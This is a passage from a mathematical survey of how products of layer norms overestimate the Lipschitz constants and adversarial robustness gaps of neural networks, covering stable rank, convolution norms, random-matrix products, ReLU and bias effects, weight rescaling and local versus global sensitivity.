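Using the Frobenius norm instead of the spectral norm multiplies each layer's contribution by $\|W\|_F/\|W\|_2$. The square of this ratio is the layer's stable rank. Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019) point out in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* that the stable rank never exceeds the ordinary rank, stays the same when the matrix is scaled by a constant, and is less sensitive than the ordinary rank to small changes in the matrix. The toy matrix has a stable rank of 13/9, or about 1.44, so its Frobenius norm is about 1.20 times its spectral norm.

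Realistic layers have much larger ratios. The hidden layer in the MNIST networks of Raghunathan and colleagues has a matrix of 500 rows and 784 columns. If a matrix of that shape has independent standard Gaussian entries, the average square of its 392,000 entries is about 1, so its Frobenius norm is about $\sqrt{392{,}000}\approx626$. Its largest singular value is about $\sqrt{500}+\sqrt{784}\approx50$. The ratio of the two norms is about 12, and the stable rank is about 155 out of a possible 500.

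A factor of 12 is tolerable in one layer, but the ratios multiply across layers. If every layer has this ratio, the Frobenius bound is about 300,000 times the spectral bound for five layers and about $9\times10^{10}$ times for ten. A final layer with a single output score does not widen the gap, because a matrix with one row has equal Frobenius and spectral norms.

All of this slack is avoidable, since the spectral norm of a fully connected layer takes little computation to calculate. The power method starts with a random vector, multiplies it by $W$ and then by the transpose of $W$, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, and the stretch factor approaches the spectral norm from below. Stopping early gives a result that is slightly too small, so a certificate based on it is not strictly valid. This matters in training, which usually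 runs only one round per weight update, as Roth and colleagues note.

### Spectral norms of convolutions

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide a small array of weights, the kernel, across the image. A convolution can be written as a matrix, which has 65,536 rows and columns for 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 32-by-32 image. Each kernel weight recurs at every image position, so the Frobenius norm of this matrix is about 32 times that of the kernel. The matrix's spectral norm is also not the same as that of the kernel rearranged as a matrix.

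Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, compare methods for computing a convolutional layer's spectral norm. The power method doesn't require writing out the layer's matrix, because multiplying by it is the same as applying the convolution. For a layer with circular padding, where the kernel wraps around the image edges, a Fourier transform splits the large matrix into one small matrix per frequency, and the largest singular value among them is the layer's exact spectral norm. Both methods take more computation as images get larger.

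Their own bound uses only the kernel. If $K$ is a kernel of height $h$ and width $w$, and $\|K\|_\sigma$ is its spectral norm as a four-dimensional array, then the layer's matrix $T$ satisfies

$$\|K\|_\sigma\;\le\;\|T\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{hw}\,\|K\|_\sigma .$$

The right-hand side is therefore at most $\sqrt{hw}$ times too large, which is 3 for the common 3-by-3 kernel, and it is exact for a 1-by-1 kernel. If fifty layers with 3-by-3 kernels all reached the worst case, the product of their bounds would be about $7\times10^{23}$ times too large. Grishina and colleagues find the bound accurate in their experiments, so the actual factor should be much smaller, but a small error in each layer still compounds. Since $\|K\|_\sigma$ is at most the kernel's Frobenius norm, 3 times that norm also bounds the spectral norm of a layer with a 3-by-3 kernel. The Frobenius norm of the full matrix is a looser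 bound, at 32 times the kernel's Frobenius norm on a 32-by-32 image.

Many networks pad the image with zeros, and the exact method for circular padding can underestimate the spectral norms of their convolutions. For example, the one-dimensional kernel $(1,-1)$ on a signal of three pixels has a spectral norm of 1.73 with circular padding and 1.80 with zero padding. The difference shrinks as the signal gets longer, but a product of norms computed with the wrong padding is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

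### When the norms of two layers multiply

Even with the exact spectral norms of every layer, the product of these norms can be too large, because it assumes that the direction a layer stretches most comes out pointing in the direction the next layer stretches most.

The toy matrix can illustrate both a pair of layers that meets this condition and a pair that does not. Its most stretched direction, $(1,-2)$, comes out as $(-3,6)$, which lies on the same line. If the second layer is the same matrix, it stretches this vector by 3 again. The two-layer network has the matrix

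$$WW=\begin{pmatrix}5&-2\\-2&8\end{pmatrix},$$

with a spectral norm of 9. The norm product is also 9, so there is no slack.

Now replace the second layer with

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is $W$ applied after a quarter turn, and its singular values are again 3 and 2. But $V$ stretches $(2,1)$ by 3 and $(1,-2)$ by only 2. A perturbation along $(1,-2)$ now grows by 3 and then by 2. A perturbation along $(2,1)$ grows by 2 and then by 3. The combined matrix is

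$$VW=\begin{pmatrix}0&6\\-6&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which stretches every vector by exactly 6. The norm product is still 9, a slack factor of 1.5. Nothing in the layer norms distinguishes the two networks. Their Frobenius norms agree as well, with a product of 13 in both cases.

How much slack a pair of layers can add depends on their other singular values. If $V$ and $W$ had singular values 3 and 0.01 with the same orthogonal arrangement, the true norm would be 0.03 and the slack factor 300. In general, an invertible layer scales every vector by at least its smallest singular value, so the slack it adds is at most its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. A layer with condition number 1 scales every direction equally and adds no slack.

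Kuang and colleagues prove that when linear layers multiply to the identity matrix, the product of their spectral norms equals the true Lipschitz constant of 1 only if every layer has a condition number of 1. For instance, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer reverses this, the network leaves its input unchanged but the product of the norms is 2 × 2 = 4.

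### Products of random layers

A network with random weights shows what happens when nothing aligns the layers. Take $L$ square layers of width $N$ with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/N$. This scale makes each layer preserve the length of a vector on average. The largest singular value of one such layer is close to 2 when $N$ is large, so the norm product is $2^L$. The product matrix has a much smaller norm:

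$$\|W^L\cdots W^1\|_2\;\to\;\sqrt{\frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L}}\;\approx\;\sqrt{eL}\qquad\text{as } N\to\infty .$$

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, give this limit for linear networks. The tool is free probability, a theory of large random matrices in which a certain transform of the singular values of a product equals the product of the layers' transforms. Each Gaussian layer contributes the factor $1/(1+z)$. Undoing the transform for $L$ layers gives the curve

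$$\lambda(z)=\frac{(1+z)^{L+1}}{z},\qquad z>0,$$

and the lowest point of this curve is the largest squared singular value. Setting the derivative to zero gives $z=1/L$, and inserting this into the curve gives $(L+1)^{L+1}/L^L$.

The following table compares the true norm with the two bounds for layers of width 1,000.

| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms | True norm | Slack of the spectral product |
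|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | $3\times10^7$ | 32 | 3.9 | 8 |
| 10 | $10^{15}$ | 1,024 | 5.3 | 190 |
| 50 | $10^{75}$ | $10^{15}$ | 11.7 | $10^{14}$ |

Multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives a loose bound because almost every direction passes through a layer with its length nearly unchanged. A perturbation along one direction doubles in length in the first layer, but the result isn't aligned with the direction the second layer stretches most, so its length stays about the same there. The most damaging perturbation is a compromise that grows a little in every layer.

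The formula is well supported. Życzkowski, Penson and colleagues (2010), in *Generating random density matrices*, give the limiting distribution of the squared singular values and state that it also holds for real matrices, which neural networks use. Pérez Castillo (2026), in *Statistical Mechanics of Random Matrices*, derives the two-layer value of 27/4 with methods from statistical physics. The limiting distribution alone does not rule out a few singular values above its edge, and even one would change the norm. Haagerup and Thorbjørnsen ruled this out in 2005 for complex Gaussian matrices, and van Handel (2025), in *The strong convergence phenomenon*, surveys newer methods that cover much more general random matrices. Pennington and colleagues also simulated networks of width 1,000 and found excellent agreement with the predicted distributions.

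Gaussian entries are not essential. *The norm of products of free random variables* proves that when each factor has mean 1, the upper edge of the product's spectrum grows at most linearly with the number of factors. This applies to the squared singular values of wide layers whose orientations are random relative to each other. If $s$ is the root-mean-square singular value of each layer, the norm of $L$ layers is then about $s^L$, up to a factor that grows no faster than $\sqrt L$. Since $s=\|W\|_F/\sqrt N$, the slack that each additional layer adds to the spectral product approaches

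$$\frac{\|W\|_2}{s}=\sqrt{\frac{N}{\text{stable rank}}} .$$

Replacing the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm loosens the bound by a further factor of $\sqrt{\text{stable rank}}$ per layer. For randomly oriented layers, this factor times the slack from multiplying spectral norms is $\sqrt N$ per layer, so the stable rank only determines how the slack splits between the two steps. An orthogonal matrix has equal singular values and a stable rank of $N$, so multiplying the spectral norms of such layers adds no slack and switching to the Frobenius norm adds all of it. A Gaussian matrix has a stable rank of about $N/4$, and multiplication adds a factor of 2 per layer. For a matrix of nearly rank one, the Frobenius norm almost equals the spectral norm, and multiplication can add a factor close to $\sqrt N$.

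This helps explain why the gap in trained networks can grow by more than a factor of 2 per layer. Layers with a stable rank of about $N/40$ would be enough to produce the average factor of 6.3 per layer in Khromov and Singh's ResNet50, although activations and the choice of inputs surely contribute too.

An experiment by Sanyal and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained two versions of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 under the same limit on the product of spectral norms, and in one version they also cut the stable ranks to 30% of their original values. The network with lower stable ranks was much less sensitive to random noise. Random noise is a weaker test than an attack, but one could not have predicted the difference from the norm product.

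### Random ReLU networks

The same effect appears when ReLUs separate the random layers. At a typical input, a ReLU switches off half of the units, so designers usually double the variance of the weights to compensate. Pennington and colleagues show that the largest squared singular value of the Jacobian then grows as about $2eL$. For ten layers, the Jacobian's norm is about 7.4, while the norm product is $(2\sqrt2)^{10}\approx33{,}000$.

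In the untrained networks of Khromov and Singh, the ratio of the norm product to the steepest measured slope grew about 13-fold between two and five hidden layers. The random-matrix formula gives about 15-fold for wide, square layers. The agreement is closer than one should expect, since their layers were only 64 units wide and not all square, but it suggests that misalignment and inactive ReLUs together account for most of the growth at initialization.

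A Jacobian at one input says nothing about the steepest slope anywhere, which might be far larger. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, settle this for networks with $d$ inputs, one output, $L$ hidden layers of width $N$ and no biases. They prove upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor. With high probability,

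$$\mathrm{Lip}_{\ell_2}\asymp\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)},\qquad \mathrm{Lip}_{\ell_\infty}\asymp d\,\sqrt{\ln(eL)} .$$

The global constant barely depends on depth, while the norm product grows exponentially with it. The ratio of the ℓ∞ constant to the ℓ2 constant is $\sqrt d$, because the gradient of a random network resembles a Gaussian vector, whose entries have similar sizes. The conversion from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 in step 1 is therefore nearly exact for these networks.

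Width also adds slack. The last weight vector in these networks has length about $\sqrt N$, and the norm product includes this full length. But small changes to any one input can move the last hidden layer only within a subspace of at most $d$ of its $N$ dimensions, and a random vector of length $\sqrt N$ has a component of length only about $\sqrt d$ in that subspace. The slack from this layer is therefore about $\sqrt{N/d}$.

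The theorem requires a width of at least a constant times $dL^6\ln(eL)$. For MNIST inputs and ten hidden layers, this is billions of units even before the constant, so the theorem describes a limit rather than any network people use. With random biases, the known upper bound grows with the square root of the depth instead of the square root of its logarithm. An earlier paper by the same group, *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023), had matching bounds for one hidden layer. Its upper bound for deeper random networks grew exponentially with depth, but much of the apparent sensitivity was slack in the proofs.

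### How training can align the layers

Training changes the orientation of the layers, and in one setting it provably removes the multiplication slack. One therefore can't estimate the slack once by assuming random orientation and then divide it out.

In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) study a deep linear network with one output, trained on two linearly separable classes. They assume a strictly decreasing loss function that approaches zero, such as the log-loss, and a starting loss no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero. They prove that under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the loss goes to zero, every layer's norm grows without limit, and each layer approaches a matrix of rank one. Each layer's output direction also converges to the direction that the next layer stretches most.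 As a result, the ratio between the norm of the network's overall weight vector and the product of the layers' Frobenius norms approaches one, so even the Frobenius product, the looser of the two norm products, becomes exact in the limit.

The proof starts from a quantity that training leaves unchanged. For neighbouring layers $W_k$ and $W_{k+1}$, gradient flow keeps

$$W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}-W_kW_k^\top$$

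constant. The matrix $W_kW_k^\top$ describes the directions in which layer $k$ sends its output and how strongly it stretches each of them. The matrix $W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}$ describes the same for the input directions of the next layer. As the weights grow, their fixed difference becomes negligible, so the two matrices nearly coincide. The last layer has a single row and therefore a single input direction, and this forces every earlier layer towards rank one.

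The theorem comes with a usable inequality. If $u_k$ is the top output direction of layer $k$ and $v_{k+1}$ the top input direction of the next layer, then

$$(u_k\cdot v_{k+1})^2\;\ge\;1-\frac{C}{\|W_{k+1}\|_2^2},$$

where $C$ depends only on the initial weights. If $C$ is 10, a spectral norm of 3 guarantees nothing and a spectral norm of 10 guarantees a squared alignment of at least 0.9. Alignment is thus a matter of how far the weights have grown from their starting point. Ji and Telgarsky prove no rate of convergence, so the theorem does not say how aligned a network is after a realistic amount of training.

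The result depends on the network having a single output. *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020) shows that with several outputs, alignment requires the same set of input directions to diagonalize both the correlations among the inputs and the correlations between inputs and targets. If the data meet this condition and the layers start out aligned, gradient descent changes only the leading singular values and the layers stay aligned. There is no reason to expect most real datasets to meet the condition exactly.

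The evidence for nonlinear networks is thinner. Ji and Telgarsky trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and tracked the ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm in its three fully connected layers. The measured ratios were much larger than their minimum possible values of 1/32, 1/64 and 0.32, so the stable ranks were well below their maximum. This agrees with the theorem's prediction of low rank, but the ratio does not measure whether neighbouring layers align, as the theorem also predicts. Also, even a random 4,096 by 4,096 Gaussian matrix has a ratio of about 1/32, twice its minimum.

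Khromov and Singh found that training reduced the ratio of the norm product to the measured slope in a very wide fully connected network, as alignment would, but that the ratio kept growing as ResNet50 trained. Neither result separates the effect of alignment from the other sources of slack, but together they make it unlikely that one correction factor fits all networks.

This slack matters most when someone uses the norm product to compare networks. If every layer has spectral norm 2, ten Gaussian layers and ten perfectly aligned layers both have a norm product of 1,024, but the true Lipschitz constant is about 5.3 for the Gaussian layers and 1,024 for the aligned ones. A network could in principle move from the first case to the second during training and become almost 200 times more sensitive without its bound changing. This is one reason some compression methods penalize alignment as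 well as layer norms.

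## Slack from activations, biases and the scaling of weights

The linear networks of the previous section are equally sensitive at every input. Real networks have an activation and a bias between each pair of weight matrices, so their sensitivity depends on which units are on. For a ReLU network, the Jacobian at an input $x$ is

$$J(x)=W^K D^{K-1}(x)\,W^{K-1}\cdots D^1(x)\,W^1,$$

where $D^k(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $k$ that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The norm product bounds the spectral norm of $J(x)$ at every input using a single fact about the matrices $D^k$, which is that their norm never exceeds 1. It uses nothing about which patterns of ones and zeros can occur.

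### The absolute value

The smallest example is the identity $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. It is a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, with weights

$$W^1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, because only one unit is on at any $x\neq0$.

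The product bound holds for any activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1, as Syed and Hu point out, and it is exact here for some of them, such as the absolute value. If the absolute value replaces the ReLU, the same weights compute $|x|+|-x|=2|x|$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The ReLU can't reach 2 with these weights because its slope is never negative.

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, turn this into a better bound. They write the ReLU as an average, $\max(0,t)=\tfrac12t+\tfrac12|t|$. A network with one hidden layer then splits into a linear half and a half with absolute values, and

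$$L\le\tfrac12\big(\|W^2W^1\|_2+\|W^2\|_2\,\|W^1\|_2\big).$$

In the example $W^2W^1=0$, so the bound is 1, which is exact. With three weight matrices, the same step gives an average of four terms, one for each way of grouping neighbouring matrices before taking norms. Combettes and Pesquet drew 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units and 3 outputs. Their bound averaged 67% of the norm product. The largest norm over all conceivable on/off patterns averaged 45%, so on average more than half of the norm product was slack. Without any ReLUs, the norm averaged 37% of the norm product, which suggests that most of this slack comes from the misalignment of random layers. They also prove that if no weight is negative, the norm of the plain matrix product $W^3W^2W^1$ is a valid bound. Nothing can cancel in such a network, so turning a unit off never increases the output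 change.

ReLUs can also make a network more sensitive than its linear counterpart, as the absolute value shows. Suppose that each layer stretches one direction far more than all others, and that the output direction $u$ of one layer and the input direction $v$ of the next are random. A wide linear network would pass almost none of the signal from one layer to the next, but a ReLU layer can turn off the units where $u_iv_i$ is negative. Scaman and Virmaux prove that the remaining terms add up to about $1/\pi$ when the layer is wide. The norm product is therefore too large by a factor of about $\pi$ for each activation layer, or roughly 100 for five weight layers. This assumes the worst on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which may not occur at any input.

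Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) prove in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that no choice of weights for $|x|$ can bring the product down to 1 when each layer's norm is its largest row sum. For a function of one variable, they add the sizes of all the changes in its slope to the absolute slopes at both ends. For $|x|$ this gives $2+1+1=4$. For a ReLU network whose norm product is $k$, this sum is at most $2k$, so $k$ must be at least 2. The sine function is never steeper than 1 either, but its slope keeps oscillating, so no finite norm product is enough to approximate it closely along the whole line.

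With spectral norms the limit is a little lower. One hidden layer still needs a product of at least 2, but two hidden layers can do better. Feed $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ into three more ReLU units through the matrix

$$\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and add up their outputs with weights 1, ½ and ½. The result is again $|x|$, and the three norms are $\sqrt2$, 1 and $\sqrt{1.5}$, with a product of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$.

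### Dead neurons

A dead neuron is a unit that is off for every input the network can receive. Kuang and colleagues give the example

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x),\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

Since $y$ is never negative, $z$ is always 0 and the true constant is 0. The norm product is $10^6$. Combettes and Pesquet's bound is also $10^6$, because it still allows for an input at which both units are on.

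Their second example shows why dead neurons are hard to detect from the weights. Let $u$ be the output of some earlier unit, and let

$$z=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(b-a-\mathrm{ReLU}(u-a)\big)$$

with $a<b$ and $\alpha$ equal to a million. As $u$ rises from $a$ to $b$, $z$ falls with slope $-\alpha$, and outside that interval it is constant. If the earlier layers can never produce a value between $a$ and $b$, this part of the network has a constant of 0. If they can, it amplifies changes in $u$ a million times. One would have to know which values of $u$ are reachable, and answering that exactly for a whole network is NP-hard.

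### Biases

Biases drop out of the norm product at step 2 of the chain. But a bias also determines where a unit turns on, and this affects which units are on together. Consider the two functions

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Each unit contributes a slope of 1 while it is on. In $f$, one unit is on when $x>1$ and the other when $x<0$, so they are never on together and the true Lipschitz constant is 1. In $g$, both are on between $-1$ and 0, and the constant is 2. Both networks have the same weights and a norm product of 2. Huster and colleagues use a pair of units that can never both be on to show that even a search over all on/off patterns can overestimate $L$.

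Kuang and colleagues extend this to $d$ hidden units, where $d$ is even. Every input weight is 1 and every output weight is 1 or $-1$, so each of the two weight matrices has spectral norm $\sqrt d$ and the norm product is $d$. For each activation, the networks in the two rows differ only in their biases.

| Activation and output weights | Biases | Norm product | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, alternating −1 and 1 | all 1 | $d$ | 0 |
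| ReLU, alternating −1 and 1 | alternating 1 and −1 | $d$ | $d/2$ |
| tanh, alternating 1 and −1 | all 0 | $d$ | 0 |
| tanh, alternating 1 and −1 | alternating 0 and 1 | $d$ | at least $0.29d$ |
| sine, all 1 | all 0 | $d$ | $d$ |
| sine, all 1 | alternating 0 and π | $d$ | 0 |

In the rows with a constant of 0, each unit cancels its neighbour exactly. Shifting half of the units makes neighbours reach their steepest slopes at different inputs, so they no longer cancel. The sine rows range from an exact bound to an infinitely loose one. Semidefinite methods get tighter bounds by using the limits on the activation's slope, but they also leave out the biases, so their bounds must hold for the worst-case biases. Kuang and colleagues conclude that this can loosen the bound by a factor of order $d$ per layer, and that the looseness can grow exponentially with depth.

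A network with one square weight matrix next to one activation layer has a tight norm bound for almost all weights and biases. If the activation comes after the matrix, some input puts every unit at its steepest slope at once, and the Jacobian there is the full weight matrix times that slope. The shallowest network in which the bound can be loose beyond those exceptions has a matrix on each side of the activation. In that network, an input that puts every unit at its steepest slope may not exist, because a few input coordinates may have to control many units.

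These hand-built networks prove that slack from dead neurons and biases can be unlimited, but they give no evidence of how large it is in trained networks.

### Rescaling the weights

The ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for every positive $c$. Multiplying a hidden unit's bias and incoming weights by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ therefore leaves the network's function exactly unchanged. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, call two networks rescaling equivalent if a series of such changes turns one into the other.

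The norm product is not the same for equivalent networks. If we rescale one of the two units in the network for $|x|$, the product becomes

$$\sqrt{c^2+1}\;\sqrt{1/c^2+1}=c+\frac1c .$$

The norm product is 2 for $c=1$, 10.1 for $c=10$ and about 1,000 for $c=1{,}000$, although all of these networks compute $|x|$. More generally, Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent network with an arbitrarily large norm product. The product changes only when units within a layer are scaled unequally, because scaling them all by the same $c$ multiplies one matrix norm by $c$ and divides the other by $c$.

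The norm product therefore depends on how a function is parameterized as well as on the function itself. Two networks that compute the same function have the same margins and the same adversarial examples, yet their certified radii can differ a thousandfold, and both certificates are valid. The smallest norm product among all equivalent networks is thus a valid bound for all of them. A network with a larger norm product than another may only have less evenly scaled weights, so a training penalty on the product can lower it partly by rescaling the weights, which does not make the function any less sensitive.

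Networks trained in the usual way are unlikely to be at the extreme end of this range, because gradient descent works badly from there. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units on four image datasets. They started either from standard random weights or from a network that computed the same function but had up to 2,000 randomly chosen units rescaled by large random factors. Standard gradient descent did far worse from the rescaled weights. One has to measure how much slack the scaling causes in an ordinary network.

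### How much rescaling repairs

Kuang and colleagues did this for their three-layer MNIST network, the one with a norm product of 26.78. It has two ReLU layers of 100 units, and they trained it with gradient descent and momentum until it reached 97% test accuracy. They then looked for positive diagonal matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ that minimize

$$\|D_1W^1\|_2\;\|D_2W^2D_1^{-1}\|_2\;\|W^3D_2^{-1}\|_2 .$$

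This problem has 200 scaling factors, one for each hidden unit, and they solved it with a standard quasi-Newton optimizer. Any choice of positive factors gives a valid bound, so stopping the optimizer early only makes the bound looser.

| Method | Bound on $L$ | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 26.78 | not reported |
| Norm product after the best rescaling found | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| Semidefinite method (*ECLipsE*) | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

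Rescaling lowered the bound by a factor of 1.22, and the semidefinite method's bound was lower by a further factor of 1.23. So rescaling alone achieved about half of the semidefinite method's improvement in about a ninth of the time. Kuang and colleagues report that the two methods give nearly the same bound in other cases, such as when the network was trained with an adaptive optimizer. The amount of slack from scaling therefore seems to depend on how the network was trained.

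The same trick works for activations such as tanh, even though rescaling the weights themselves would change the function. The diagonal matrix of activation slopes commutes with a diagonal matrix of scaling factors, so the factors can be inserted into the Jacobian formula, where they cancel. This improves the bound without changing the network.

### What rescaling cannot remove

A network with one input, one output and one hidden layer shows the limits of rescaling. Let $w_i$ be the weight into hidden unit $i$ and $v_i$ the weight out of it. After the best rescaling, the norm product is $\sum_i|v_iw_i|$. The true Lipschitz constant is the largest value of $|\sum_i v_iw_i|$ over the groups of units that are on together at some input. Rescaling therefore can't remove the slack from opposite signs that cancel or from units that are never on at the same time. The product for $|x|$ stays at 2,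 and the products in the table of bias constructions stay at $d$. The dead-neuron example has one unit per layer, so rescaling leaves its bound at $10^6$.

Ill-conditioned layers that cancel are a partial exception. For the earlier pair of layers that doubles one coordinate, halves the other and then reverses this, rescaling the two hidden units removes all the slack, because the distortion runs along the units' own axes. It is less effective on the pair

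$$W^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

These also multiply to the identity, so the linear network has a true constant of 1. The norm product is 102, and the best rescaling lowers it to about 20. Lowering it to 1 would require mixing the hidden coordinates. This can be done in a linear network without changing its function, but not in a ReLU network, because a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately.

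The path-norm, which goes back to earlier work by Neyshabur and others, can remove all the scaling slack in large networks without an optimizer, provided that one measures layers by their largest row sums. It multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. Rescaling a unit doesn't change any path's product, so it doesn't change the path-norm. In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) prove that the largest such sum for any single output is a valid Lipschitz bound for ℓ∞ perturbations, never exceeds the product of row-sum norms, and equals that product after the best rescaling. Computing it takes one run of a slightly modified network, with absolute values in place of the weights and an input of all ones.

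On a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the path-norm summed over all 1,000 outputs was $1.3\times10^{30}$, so the path-norm of the largest single output is at least $10^{27}$. On another ResNet18, Khromov and Singh measured Jacobian norms of at most about 280. After conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, this means that a very small ℓ∞ perturbation of those images changes any score by at most about 110,000 times the perturbation's size. The two networks have different weights, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 orders of magnitude. The path-norm is a global bound, and it adds up all paths as if every one were active and none cancelled another.

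## Slack from worst-case inputs, from the loss and from weak attacks

Even the exact global Lipschitz constant $L$ can give a bound that is far too high. Step 4 of the chain applies $L$ to every input, although the network may be that steep only where no data lie. Step 5 treats the loss as if it always rose at its steepest rate. People also compare the bound with a gap measured using an attack, which may have missed the worst perturbation.

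### Steep regions where no data lie

Roth and colleagues illustrate the problem with step 4 with an ideal robust classifier, whose scores are nearly constant within each class and change abruptly between classes. Those abrupt changes determine its global Lipschitz constant, so a global bound can be arbitrarily loose.

In an example with one input and one score, the classifier predicts class 1 when the score is positive, and all data lie at $x\le-1$ or $x\ge1$. The score is −5 below −0.1 and 5 above 0.1, and it rises linearly with slope 50 in between. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can't change the score of any data point, so the robustness gap is zero. The exact global Lipschitz constant is 50, which gives a bound of 50 × 0.5 = 25 on the change in score. The certified radius at $x=1$ is 5/50 = 0.1, although the decision boundary is a distance of 1 away.

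Suppose the score is instead $5x$ between −1 and 1 and constant outside. The predictions stay the same, the global constant falls tenfold to 5, and the certified radius at $x=1$ rises to 1. But the attacker can now lower the score at $x=1$ from 5 to 2.5, which raises the log-loss by 0.07, so the smoother classifier has a larger robustness gap.

The effective Lipschitz constant of Khromov and Singh, the steepest slope on and around the data, lies between the global constant and their lower estimate from the training set:

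$$L=\sup_{x}\|J(x)\|_2\;\ge\;\sup_{x\in\mathcal D^+}\|J(x)\|_2\;\ge\;\max_{x\in S}\|J(x)\|_2 .$$

Here $\mathcal D^+$ is the region where data occur together with its surroundings, and $S$ is the training set.

The robustness gap depends on something smaller still. For an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of $\delta$, the only slopes that matter at an input $x$ are those within distance $\delta$ of it. If $L_\delta(x)$ is the largest of these, then

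$$\Delta_2^{\mathrm{adv}}\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\delta\;\mathbb E\big[L_\delta(x)\big],$$

because the straight line from $x$ to the attacked input never leaves that neighbourhood. This is an average over inputs, while $L$ and the effective constant are maxima. A few very steep inputs can raise a maximum a lot and hardly move the average. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, Khromov and Singh found a long right tail of Jacobian norms, which suggests that these networks are fairly flat around most images and steep around a few.

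### Whether steep regions lie near decision boundaries

There is a simple reason to expect steep slopes between classes. Suppose two inputs of different classes lie a distance $D$ apart and have margins $m_1$ and $m_2$. On the straight line between them, the score of one class relative to the other has to fall by at least $m_1+m_2$. Somewhere on that line, the Jacobian norm must therefore be at least

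$$\frac{m_1+m_2}{\sqrt2\,D}.$$

The line crosses a decision boundary, and training with the log-loss keeps increasing the margins on both sides. This makes the function somewhat steep between classes, but it doesn't rule out an even steeper region elsewhere.

The clearest evidence is Khromov and Singh's two-dimensional network, whose steepest slopes lay along the boundary. For networks on MNIST1D, they collected about a million inputs by adding test examples and weighted averages of pairs of examples to the training set. Many of these averages should fall between classes. The steepest slope among all these inputs was still much closer to the steepest slope at a training example than to the norm product.

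Steep stretches also seem to be short. In a network with 256 hidden units, the steepest slope at any training example was 19.4 after 50,000 epochs, while the largest ratio of output change to distance between any two training examples was 8.8.

Results on a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 are less clear. Misclassified images had large Jacobian norms more often than correctly classified ones, which fits the idea that steep regions lie near decision boundaries. But the largest norms in the two groups were similar, and the correlation between an image's loss and its Jacobian norm was only 0.03. The low correlation is weak evidence against the idea, because a confidently misclassified image has a high loss but may be far from any boundary.

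### The case for a global constant

A local constant holds only on the region where someone measured or bounded it. One measured around training images may not hold around test images, and is even less likely to hold around images from a different camera or hospital. Roth and colleagues note that global bounds carry over from the training set to the test set automatically. Barsbey and colleagues cite distribution shift as their reason for bounding the global constant, even though the bound is looser.

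Their other reason is the universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools the network on many inputs. Such a perturbation needs a direction that the network amplifies almost everywhere, and in their experiments compressible networks were more vulnerable to these perturbations.

The bound with $\mathbb E[L_\delta(x)]$ already covers universal perturbations, because one shared perturbation can't do more damage on average than perturbations chosen separately for each input. This weakens them as an argument for the global constant $L$. That constant also doesn't identify a shared direction, because the network may reach it at only one input. The leading singular directions of the weight matrices are more informative about shared directions, and the layer norms measure how strongly each layer amplifies those singular directions.

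Slack from step 4 would also matter less if global and local sensitivity rose and fell together. Barsbey and colleagues checked this on small MNIST networks whose hidden layers had different ranks. For each of 1,000 test images, they divided the change an attack caused in the last hidden layer by the length of the perturbation. The largest and average ratios correlated closely with each other and with the global bound. This is encouraging for comparing such networks, but they differed mainly in rank, and the result may not extend to networks that differ in depth or training method.

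### The loss is nearly flat for confident predictions

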